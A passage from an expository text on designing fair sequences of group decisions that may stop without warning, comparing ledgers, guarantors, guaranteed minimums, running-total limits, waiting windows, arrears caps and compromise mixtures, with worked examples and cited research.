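| Reserved decisions | Yes, if the dates are public | No | Only for dates before closure | No |
| Outside guarantor | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The operator can keep the ledger outside the model, in an ordinary database that each new version must use, and give a copy to an auditor. Each entry should describe the decision as well as B's score, because a new model may score the same loss differently. Before retiring the old model, the operator can have both models score a sample of past decisions. If the old model scores B's favourite at 10 and the compromise at 4, and the new one scores them at 5 and 2, arrears of 4 on the old scale become 2 on the new one. However, somebody has to protect this sensitive record of who lost what, and mistakes will stay in it unless people can challenge its entries.

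A *duty on successors* requires any replacement to take on the old system's debts, as the surviving company in a merger takes on the other's. The operator can write this into its contract with each new supplier. New members of A may then have to wait because of decisions that never benefited them. A large inherited debt may also discourage the operator from replacing a poor or unsafe model. The designer can reduce both problems by capping the debt that passes to a successor and making the operator settle the rest before the switch.

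*Settlement during the notice period* should start on the day the operator announces the closure, and the system should defer no new losses after that. Eight weeks' notice may be enough to repay B alone, but other groups may be waiting too. Suppose B and a third group are each owed 30 points, and each weekly decision can repay 6 points to only one of them without changing what the other is owed. Eight decisions repay only 48 of the 60 points. If the two groups split these equally, each is still owed 6 points, and a successor or guarantor would have to make up the difference. The drawback of settlement is that the system spends its last weeks repaying old debts, even when another option would do more good.

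*Extra credit for delay* increases B's claim the longer B waits, as interest does in takings law. If the credit also has to cover the risk that the system stops before B is repaid, a debt of 4 points grows to 11 after a year in a system with a mean life of 52 weeks. A then has to give up more to repay B, and the operator has more to gain by defaulting. A small credit for the wait, with separate security against default, is safer.

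*Reserved decisions* work like the railway's deposit. Before A begins a three-week turn, the operator can reserve dates for B in a public calendar that the operator can't change alone. B will lose 12 points during A's turn and need two weeks of its favourite to recover. Copying the railway's double deposit would mean reserving four weeks and releasing any that B didn't need. Reserving weeks makes the system less flexible, and A may have far more at stake in a reserved week than B does. A simpler way to protect B is to let it go first. A then has to wait for repayment and bears the risk that the system stops before then, but A is also in a better position to insist on its turn if the operator depends on money from A's members.

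An *outside guarantor*, such as an insurer or a public fund, can pay B if the system closes suddenly. Suppose it agrees to pay £100 for each point of arrears, the system's mean life is 52 weeks, and A goes first. The guarantor can expect to pay about £1,020 over the system's life if turns last 13 weeks, but only about £11 if they last one week. Shorter turns make the guarantee cheaper because B is never owed much.

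The operator or the groups would have to pay for the guarantee, and money can't replace every kind of loss. A guaranteed operator may also take less care to avoid default, so the guarantor should be able to recover its payments from the operator. The guarantee must continue to cover losses groups have already borne, even if the guarantor stops covering new ones. Otherwise B would depend on the guarantor's willingness to renew the guarantee, much as the workers waiting for TAA depended on Congress.

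## Combining a minimum with later repayment

Even if a guarantor backs B's claim, B gets nothing from the system during A's turn. A *hybrid scheme* guarantees every group a minimum in each decision and repays the remaining losses over time. A designer can also limit how low a group's total may fall, how long it may wait for a win, or how large its arrears may grow. Each of these limits can reduce total welfare, but leaves a group with less to lose if the system stops.

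### A guaranteed share plus credits

In 2023, Midhul Vuppalapati and colleagues designed a hybrid called Karma for people who share computing resources. Each user owns part of a common pool, and their needs vary over time. In every round, Karma guarantees each user a fixed fraction of their own share, if they want it, and gives the rest to whoever has received least so far.

Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos (2022), in *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands*, analyse a rule of this form. If *n* users have equal claims on *R* units, and user *i* wants *d* units this round, the user receives an amount *r* with

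$$\min\left\{d_i,\ \alpha\frac{R}{n}\right\}\le r_i\le d_i$$

The rule then uses the remaining units to raise the lowest running totals. If *α* is 0, past allocations determine how all the units are divided, and if *α* is 1, every user gets as much of their own share as they want to use. Fikioris and colleagues prove that each user's total is at least *α* times what they would have had using only their own share. A user can gain at most 50% by hiding demand in one round to get priority later, and succeeding requires knowing everyone's future demands.

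In *Credit Fairness*, Zahedi and Freeman use an example to show what happens when a rule has no memory of earlier rounds. Three agents each contribute one unit per round. Agents 1 and 2 want two units in every round. Agent 3 wants nothing in the first two rounds and six units in the third. In each of the first two rounds, agents 1 and 2 each take 1.5 units, their own plus half of agent 3's. The table shows how three rules would divide the units in round three, with Karma set to guarantee each agent half of its share.

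| Rule | Agents 1 and 2 in round three | Agent 3 in round three | Totals after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless equal shares | 1 each | 1 | 4, 4 and 1 |
| Karma | 0.5 each | 2 | 3.5, 3.5 and 2 |
| LendRecoup | 0 each | 3 | 3, 3 and 3 |

LendRecoup, Zahedi and Freeman's own mechanism, gives an agent a credit for each unit it lends and takes one away for each unit it borrows. By round three, agent 3 has two credits and the other agents owe one each. Each agent can claim its own unit plus its balance, so agent 3 can claim all three units and the others none.

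Repayment can therefore push borrowers below a floor. If agents 1 and 2 each need half a unit to keep an essential service running, both services shut down in round three under LendRecoup. Karma's floor keeps them running, but agent 3 recovers only one of the two units it lent and has to wait for the other, which it loses if the system stops first.

If the system stops after round two, agents 1 and 2 have three units each, while agent 3 has none and its two credits lapse. If agent 3 goes back to using its own unit, it gets one unit in round three instead of the three it would have received under LendRecoup. Still, it is no worse off than if it had never joined the pool, because it had no use for the units it lent. B is in a weaker position in the weekly example because it wants to choose the restaurant in the weeks when A chooses. If the system stops after A's first turn, B ends up with 4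 points fewer than the compromise would have given it.

Zahedi and Freeman also simulated 50 agents over 500 rounds, using records of demand for processing power on a Google computing cluster, and repeated the simulation 50 times. About 36% of agents ended up worse off under Karma than if they had used only their own shares, though even the worst-hit agent lost only about 4% on average. No agent ended up worse off under LendRecoup or the memoryless rule, but LendRecoup's distribution was more even. Relative to their shares, the worst-off agent received 26% as much as the best-off under LendRecoup, compared with 8% under the memoryless rule and 39% under Karma. Total use of the pool was the same under all the rules.

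Karma can harm a user who never borrowed from anyone. Suppose two users own one unit each. For ten rounds, one of them needs exactly one unit and the other needs nothing, so nobody borrows. In round eleven, both want two units. Karma gives the idle user 1.5 units and the regular user 0.5, because the idle user has received less so far. LendRecoup would give them one unit each, because the idle user never gave anything up for the other. A ledger for groups should likewise record both what each group received and what it gave up for others.

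Zahedi and Freeman call a rule *credit fair* if, among other conditions, no agent gets more than its own share plus its balance while another agent that wants more gets less than its own share plus balance. They prove that no credit-fair rule can use every unit that some agent wants, ignore agents' identities and give no agent a reason to lie, all at once. In their proof, an agent that reports its demand honestly receives four units over five rounds. If it pretends to want nothing in round one, it loses one unit then but gains half a unit in round two and a full unit in round five, for a total of four and a half. Under LendRecoup, an agent can't gain in the current round by lying, but one that can foresee later rounds may gain overall.

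The guaranteed minimum may also be weaker than it looks. *Credit Fairness* interprets fractional amounts as lotteries over whole units, so a guaranteed half unit can mean an even chance of one unit or none. A minimum guaranteed only in expectation can't serve as a floor for basic needs.

Another mechanism, karma, lets people bid their credits. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, tested it on 400 people recruited online, in groups of 20. In each of 50 rounds, a computer paired the participants at random and privately told each one how urgently they needed a resource. The higher bidder won and paid the bid, and the system shared all the payments among the group. About 90% of participants did better than they would have under random allocation, and most of the others had stopped bidding actively.

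Bidding with credits would let B save its claim for the week that matters most, which a fixed rota can't do. But Elokda and colleagues recommend bidding for resources that people will share indefinitely. If credits expire on a known date, the best bid depends on how much time is left. If the system may stop without notice, a group that saves its credits for an important decision may lose them all.

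### Keeping the running total above a limit

A *running-total guarantee* promises that a group's cumulative welfare never falls below a set level, whenever the sequence stops. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, study this kind of promise for a system that learns by trying different options. They imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its web page but can never afford to fall more than 10% behind what the current page would have earned. If *r* is what the system earns in each round, *b* is what the default option would have earned and *γ* is the permitted shortfall, the system must satisfy

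$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} r_s\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\sum_{s=1}^{t} b_s\qquad\text{for every round } t$$

The difference between the two sides is a budget that grows each time the system chooses the default. The system can use this budget later to try options that might do worse than the default.

Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, apply the limit to each round separately:

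$$r_t\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,b_t\qquad\text{for every round } t$$

A per-decision floor guarantees each group a minimum expected reward in every decision. One example is a medical trial, where good results for earlier patients don't help the patient who receives a bad treatment today. The designer needs this stricter limit if each decision affects different people, because a running total makes sense only if the same people stay in the group.

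In the weekly example, suppose the compromise is the default and the permitted shortfall is 10%, so each group must get at least 3.6 points per week. The system can never choose either favourite if this minimum applies to each week separately, but if it applies to the running total, the system can start taking turns after nine weeks of compromise.

| Week | Choice | A's total | B's total | Required total |
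|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Compromise (as in weeks 1 to 8) | 36 | 36 | 32.4 |
| 10 | A's favourite | 46 | 36 | 36 |
| 11 | B's favourite | 46 | 46 | 39.6 |
| 12 | A's favourite | 56 | 46 | 43.2 |
| 13 | B's favourite | 56 | 56 | 46.8 |

B's total just meets the requirement in week 10, and neither group will come that close to falling short again if the groups keep alternating. The nine compromises cause a one-time loss of 18 points of total welfare, compared with 104 points every year under the weekly floor. Whenever the sequence stops, B has at least 90% of what it would have had from always compromising, so the designer doesn't need to estimate how long the system will last.

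If each turn lasts *m* weeks, the system must compromise for *m*(1 − *γ*)/*γ* weeks before the first turn. If the groups alternate weekly, this takes four weeks for a permitted shortfall of 20% and one week for 50%. With quarterly (13-week) turns and a permitted shortfall of 10%, it takes 117 weeks, so this design works best with short turns.

The calculation assumes that the designer knows the payoffs. If the system is still learning them, Wu and colleagues have it use pessimistic estimates to check whether the budget can cover a risky choice, and choose the default if the budget might run out. They find this much better than building up the whole budget before trying anything new. They also prove that, when the options' average rewards stay the same over time, a promise that applied only on the last day would not improve the worst-case guarantee on what the system earns. A designer should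 therefore ask for evidence before accepting a claim that such a promise would let the system earn more.

Learning systems can also meet a floor in each round while giving up little reward. Moradipari and colleagues show that the number of times their method must fall back on an inferior default grows only about logarithmically with the number of rounds. But they measure both performance and the floor by a single reward, so the best option meets the floor, and the system can choose it once it has learned enough. In the weekly example, the options with the highest total leave one group with nothing, so the system must keep avoiding them to meet the floor, however much it learns.

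A model with several participants may have a floor that doesn't protect each of them. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) studies agents with different preferences who all have to take the same action, and its floor applies to their average reward. In the weekly example, A's favourite gives an average of 5, more than the compromise's 4, so choosing it every week would meet such a floor while B received nothing. A designer who borrows these methods has to give each group its own floor.

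### Limiting how long a group waits

A *window guarantee* gives each group at least one favourable decision in every run of a fixed number of decisions. Lackner and Jan Maly call a run of decisions that all go against someone a *dry spell*. They prove that a voting rule can't limit dry spells if it bases people's weights only on how many decisions they have won, or only on how many they have lost, because these counts don't show when the wins or losses happened.

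For example, under the earlier rule that counts only wins, the curry lovers had to wait through eight pizza dinners after ten agreed dinners. After 100 agreed dinners, they would have to wait through 68.

Other rules do limit dry spells, as the table shows for eight people.

| Rule | How it works | Longest possible dry spell |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating dictatorship | Each person decides in turn | 7 decisions |
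| Perpetual Reset | A person's weight grows by 1 after each loss and returns to 1 after a win | 13 |
| Phragmén's rule | Supporters of the winning option share its burden | 14 |

The rule with the shortest limit on dry spells isn't necessarily the best. Lackner and Maly call rotating dictatorship unacceptable because it uses only one person's preferences in each round. They show that any rule with an equally short limit must, in the worst case, do the same in arbitrarily many rounds. Perpetual Reset uses everyone's preferences but doesn't give groups proportional shares. Phragmén's rule gives groups proportional shares, and its longest dry spell is only one decision longer than Perpetual Reset's.

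A designer may want shorter windows for larger groups. Suppose the system guarantees A a win in every two consecutive decisions, B one in every three and C one in every six, and each decision can favour only one group. No schedule can meet these guarantees, even though they require exactly as many wins as there are decisions (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1). If C wins a decision, A must win the ones immediately before and after it, which leaves B without a win in those three decisions. Hazon and colleagues use this example, a classic from the study of *pinwheel scheduling*, to show that a system can't always give groups their exact share in every stretch of time.

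The same argument applies if C asks for only one decision in a thousand, so promises that take up only slightly more than 5/6 of the decisions can already be impossible to keep. The computer scientist Akitoshi Kawamura proved in 2024 that 5/6 is always safe. If group *g* has a window of *w* decisions, a schedule exists whenever

$$\sum_g \frac{1}{w_g}\le\frac{5}{6}$$

If the reciprocals of the windows add up to more than 1, no schedule exists. If the sum is between 5/6 and 1, the designer has to check whether those particular windows allow one. For example, windows of 2, 4 and 4 give a sum of exactly 1, and the system can meet them by repeating the order A, B, A, C. A compromise that counts as a win for several groups at once would make more combinations possible.

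A window limits how long a group waits but doesn't ensure that the group recovers what it lost. If B gets its favourite one week in three and nothing in the other two, it averages 3.3 points a week, less than the compromise would give it. With a baseline of 4, its arrears grow by 2 points every three weeks and reach 34 after 51 weeks, even though B always gets its favourite within the promised window.

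### Capping arrears

A cap forbids any decision that would raise a group's arrears above a set amount. In the weekly example, with a baseline of 4, a cap of 12 points lets A have its favourite for three weeks in a row before the system must choose something else. If the system stops suddenly, B is at most 12 points below its baseline. If both groups start level, any cap below 4, including zero, allows only the compromise, because a single loss puts a group 4 points in arrears.

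The designer should also require the system to choose B's favourite within a set time after B reaches the cap. Choosing it twice would repay all 12 points. Without this rule, the system could choose the compromise every week without exceeding the cap, and B would stay 12 points behind permanently.

Unlike a cap, a running-total guarantee lets the shortfall grow over time. A limit of 10% below the compromise allows B to fall about 21 points behind after a year and 104 after five years, and a two-month notice period is too short to repay 104 points. A designer can use both limits, the percentage to protect B in the early weeks and the cap to protect it later.

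The available options must be able to meet the baseline. Suppose the designer chooses a baseline of 5, the average from taking turns, and a cap of 5. After one compromise, both groups are 1 point behind, and the cap rules out each group's favourite because it would leave the other group 6 points behind. The system has to keep compromising until both groups are 5 points behind, after which the cap forbids every option. With a baseline of 4, the compromise is always available because it doesn't add to either group's arrears.

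For decisions counted as wins and losses, Hazon and colleagues have a rule that keeps unspent budgets small however long the system runs. Each person starts with no budget and receives 1/*n* of a unit before every decision, where *n* is the number of people. The system picks the option whose first-choice supporters have the largest combined budget, then charges those supporters up to one unit in total. With two options, all the unspent budgets total less than one unit after every decision. Each group therefore gets at least its proportional number of wins, rounded down, in any stretch of decisions. With three options, it may get one fewer.

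With the eight friends, this rule produces the same order of wins as the table of eight rounds, and curry wins at least once in any three consecutive dinners. Applying the rule doesn't require knowing when the sequence will end. But the rule counts every win equally, so it doesn't cap arrears measured in points.

A cap on what the system owes a group should prevent new losses without cancelling old ones. In the bidding experiment by Elokda and colleagues, nobody could hold more than 18 credits, and the system gave any further credits to other participants. This kept balances manageable, but under the same rule a group that had already waited a long time would earn nothing for waiting longer. If B reaches the cap, the system should have to favour B rather than stop counting B's losses.

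The cap should depend on how the operator would repay the arrears if the system closed. If the operator could repay 48 points to one group during the notice period, the arrears of all the groups that need separate repayments should stay below 48 points in total. The cap should also apply to individuals where the records allow it, since some people can lose much more than their group's average.

### Mixing the compromise with turns

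If the system can divide a decision, it can also make each turn less one-sided by spending a share *x* of the week's resources on the compromise and the rest on one group's favourite. The group that is waiting then gets 4*x* and the other gets 10 − 6*x*. When *x* is a half, the waiting group gets 2 and the other gets 7.

Let *p* be the chance that B gets its turn after A's. Over one turn each, B's expected total is

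$$4x+p\,(10-6x)=x\,(4+4p)+(1-x)\,10p$$

This is a weighted average of what B would get from always compromising, 4 + 4*p*, and from taking turns, 10*p*. An average can't be higher than the larger of the two, so a group that cares only about its expected total never strictly prefers a mixture. It should choose the compromise if *p* is below the break-even chance of two-thirds and turns if *p* is above it. At exactly two-thirds, every mixture is equally good.

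A group that dislikes risk may reasonably choose a mixture of compromising and taking turns. Suppose B has an 80% chance of getting its turn and values a total number of points at its square root. Taking turns gives B 8 points on average and compromising gives it 7.2, but B's best choice is to spend about 56% on the compromise. It then gets 2.2 points if the system stops after the first week, and 8.9 over both weeks if it continues. If B's chance of getting its turn were below about 74%, it would prefer to compromise all the time.

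A basic threshold gives a simpler reason for mixing. If B's members need at least 2 points from every decision, *x* has to be at least a half. If B's turn is likely enough to come, there is no reason to raise *x* further, because doing so lowers the total.

The designer may also have no reliable estimate of *p*. Hazon and colleagues use a voting example to show why this matters. Four people each have a different favourite, and all of them rank the same compromise second. With two rounds, the standard of fairness in their example requires the compromise to win at least once, because otherwise the two people whose favourites lost would get nothing. With four rounds, each favourite has to win once, so the compromise can't win at all. The first two rounds look the same in both cases, so a system that doesn't know how many there will be can't always make the right choice.

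A *minimax regret* rule chooses the mixture whose worst mistake is smallest. Here, B's regret is the difference between what it gets per decision and what the better of the two pure schemes would have given it, if the designer had known *p*. Always compromising gives B 4 points per decision. Taking turns gives it 10*p*/(1 + *p*), which rises from 0 when its turn never comes to 5 when its turn is certain. The largest regret occurs at one of these extremes:

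$$\text{largest regret}=\max\{\,4(1-x),\ x\,\}$$

| Share of compromise | B's welfare while waiting | B's welfare in its turn | Regret if its turn never comes | Regret if its turn is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The two regrets are equal at *x* = 0.8, where B gets 3.2 points while waiting and 5.2 in its turn. Total welfare is then 8.4 a week, compared with 8 from always compromising and 10 from taking turns. The same mixture minimises regret when turns are longer, if *p* is the chance that the system survives until B's turn starts.

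The 0.8 share assumes that *p* could have any value, including zero. If the designer has good evidence that B's turn is at least 50% likely to come, the best share of compromise falls to 0.4, and if the chance is at least two-thirds, it falls to zero. Measuring regret by B's totals over two weeks, instead of its average per decision, would change the 0.8 to two-thirds. The designer should start with 0.8 when little is known about how long the system will last, and lower it as evidence grows that B's turn will come.

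The mixture works only if decisions can be divided. A city can divide a grant budget or staff hours among several uses, but eight friends can't eat 80% of a dinner in one restaurant and 20% in another. Even when a decision can be divided, half the resources may not bring half the benefit. For example, half the funding for a training course may pay for nothing useful.

A lottery that picks the compromise 80% of the time would give each group the same averages without dividing anything. But B would get nothing in the weeks when A's favourite won the draw, so its minimum would be guaranteed only in expectation. Compromising for four weeks and then alternating is usually a better substitute. B's running average never falls below 3.2 points per week, and it approaches 5 in the long run, compared with 4.2 under the mixture. B still gets nothing during A's turns, so this doesn't work if every decision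 has to meet a basic need.

### Choosing a hybrid and checking that it works

A designer can choose and set up a hybrid in six steps:

1. Apply the earlier test for deferrable losses, and set a floor for any loss that fails it. No credit or cap should override this floor.
2. Ask what would hurt each group most if the system stopped tomorrow. If the answer is one very bad decision, use a guaranteed share or a mixture. If it is a low total, use a running-total guarantee. Use a window if the group can't wait long for a win, and a cap if the operator could repay only a small debt.
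3. Check on past decisions that the options can meet the chosen limit for every group at once. For windows, add up their shares of the decisions and aim for no more than 5/6.
4. Set the numbers using the system's shortest plausible life and the length of notice the operator can guarantee.
5. Decide in advance which promise gives way when two conflict. If repaying agent 3 would leave the borrowers without an essential service, the system should repay it over more rounds.
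6. Run the scheme on past decisions, stop it after each one in turn, and record how far below its baseline every group would be.

The last step is the most informative because it tests the scheme against the event it is meant to withstand. In the weekly example, with nine weeks of compromise followed by weekly turns, B would never be more than 4 points below a baseline of 4 points a week. A real sequence won't be so regular, so the designer should repeat the test with the important decisions moved to the worst possible weeks.

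Once the system is running, an auditor should check how often each limit affects a decision. A running-total guarantee with a 10% shortfall should allow weekly turns after nine compromises. If the system is still compromising in week 30, its estimates of welfare may be too pessimistic or its turns too long, and the groups are losing welfare to a weekly floor that nobody chose. If a cap or floor never affects a decision, it may be too loose to protect anyone.

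The auditor should also compare groups. If B keeps reaching its cap and A never does, the system routinely makes B wait for repayment, even if it eventually repays every loss. If B reaches the cap and stays there, the system has stopped B's losses from growing but isn't repaying them. Large unspent balances are another warning sign, because the group may have given up on using them or may not have had a decision worth spending them on, so the auditor should ask its members which it is.

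Some failures don't break any of the limits. A system can satisfy a window by favouring B in a trivial decision just before the deadline, so the auditor should check how important B's wins are. The auditor should also check which groups lose out when the system repays others. If the same borrowers drop to their minimum every time the system repays a lender, that minimum has become their normal level of service, and the designer should reduce how much groups can borrow.
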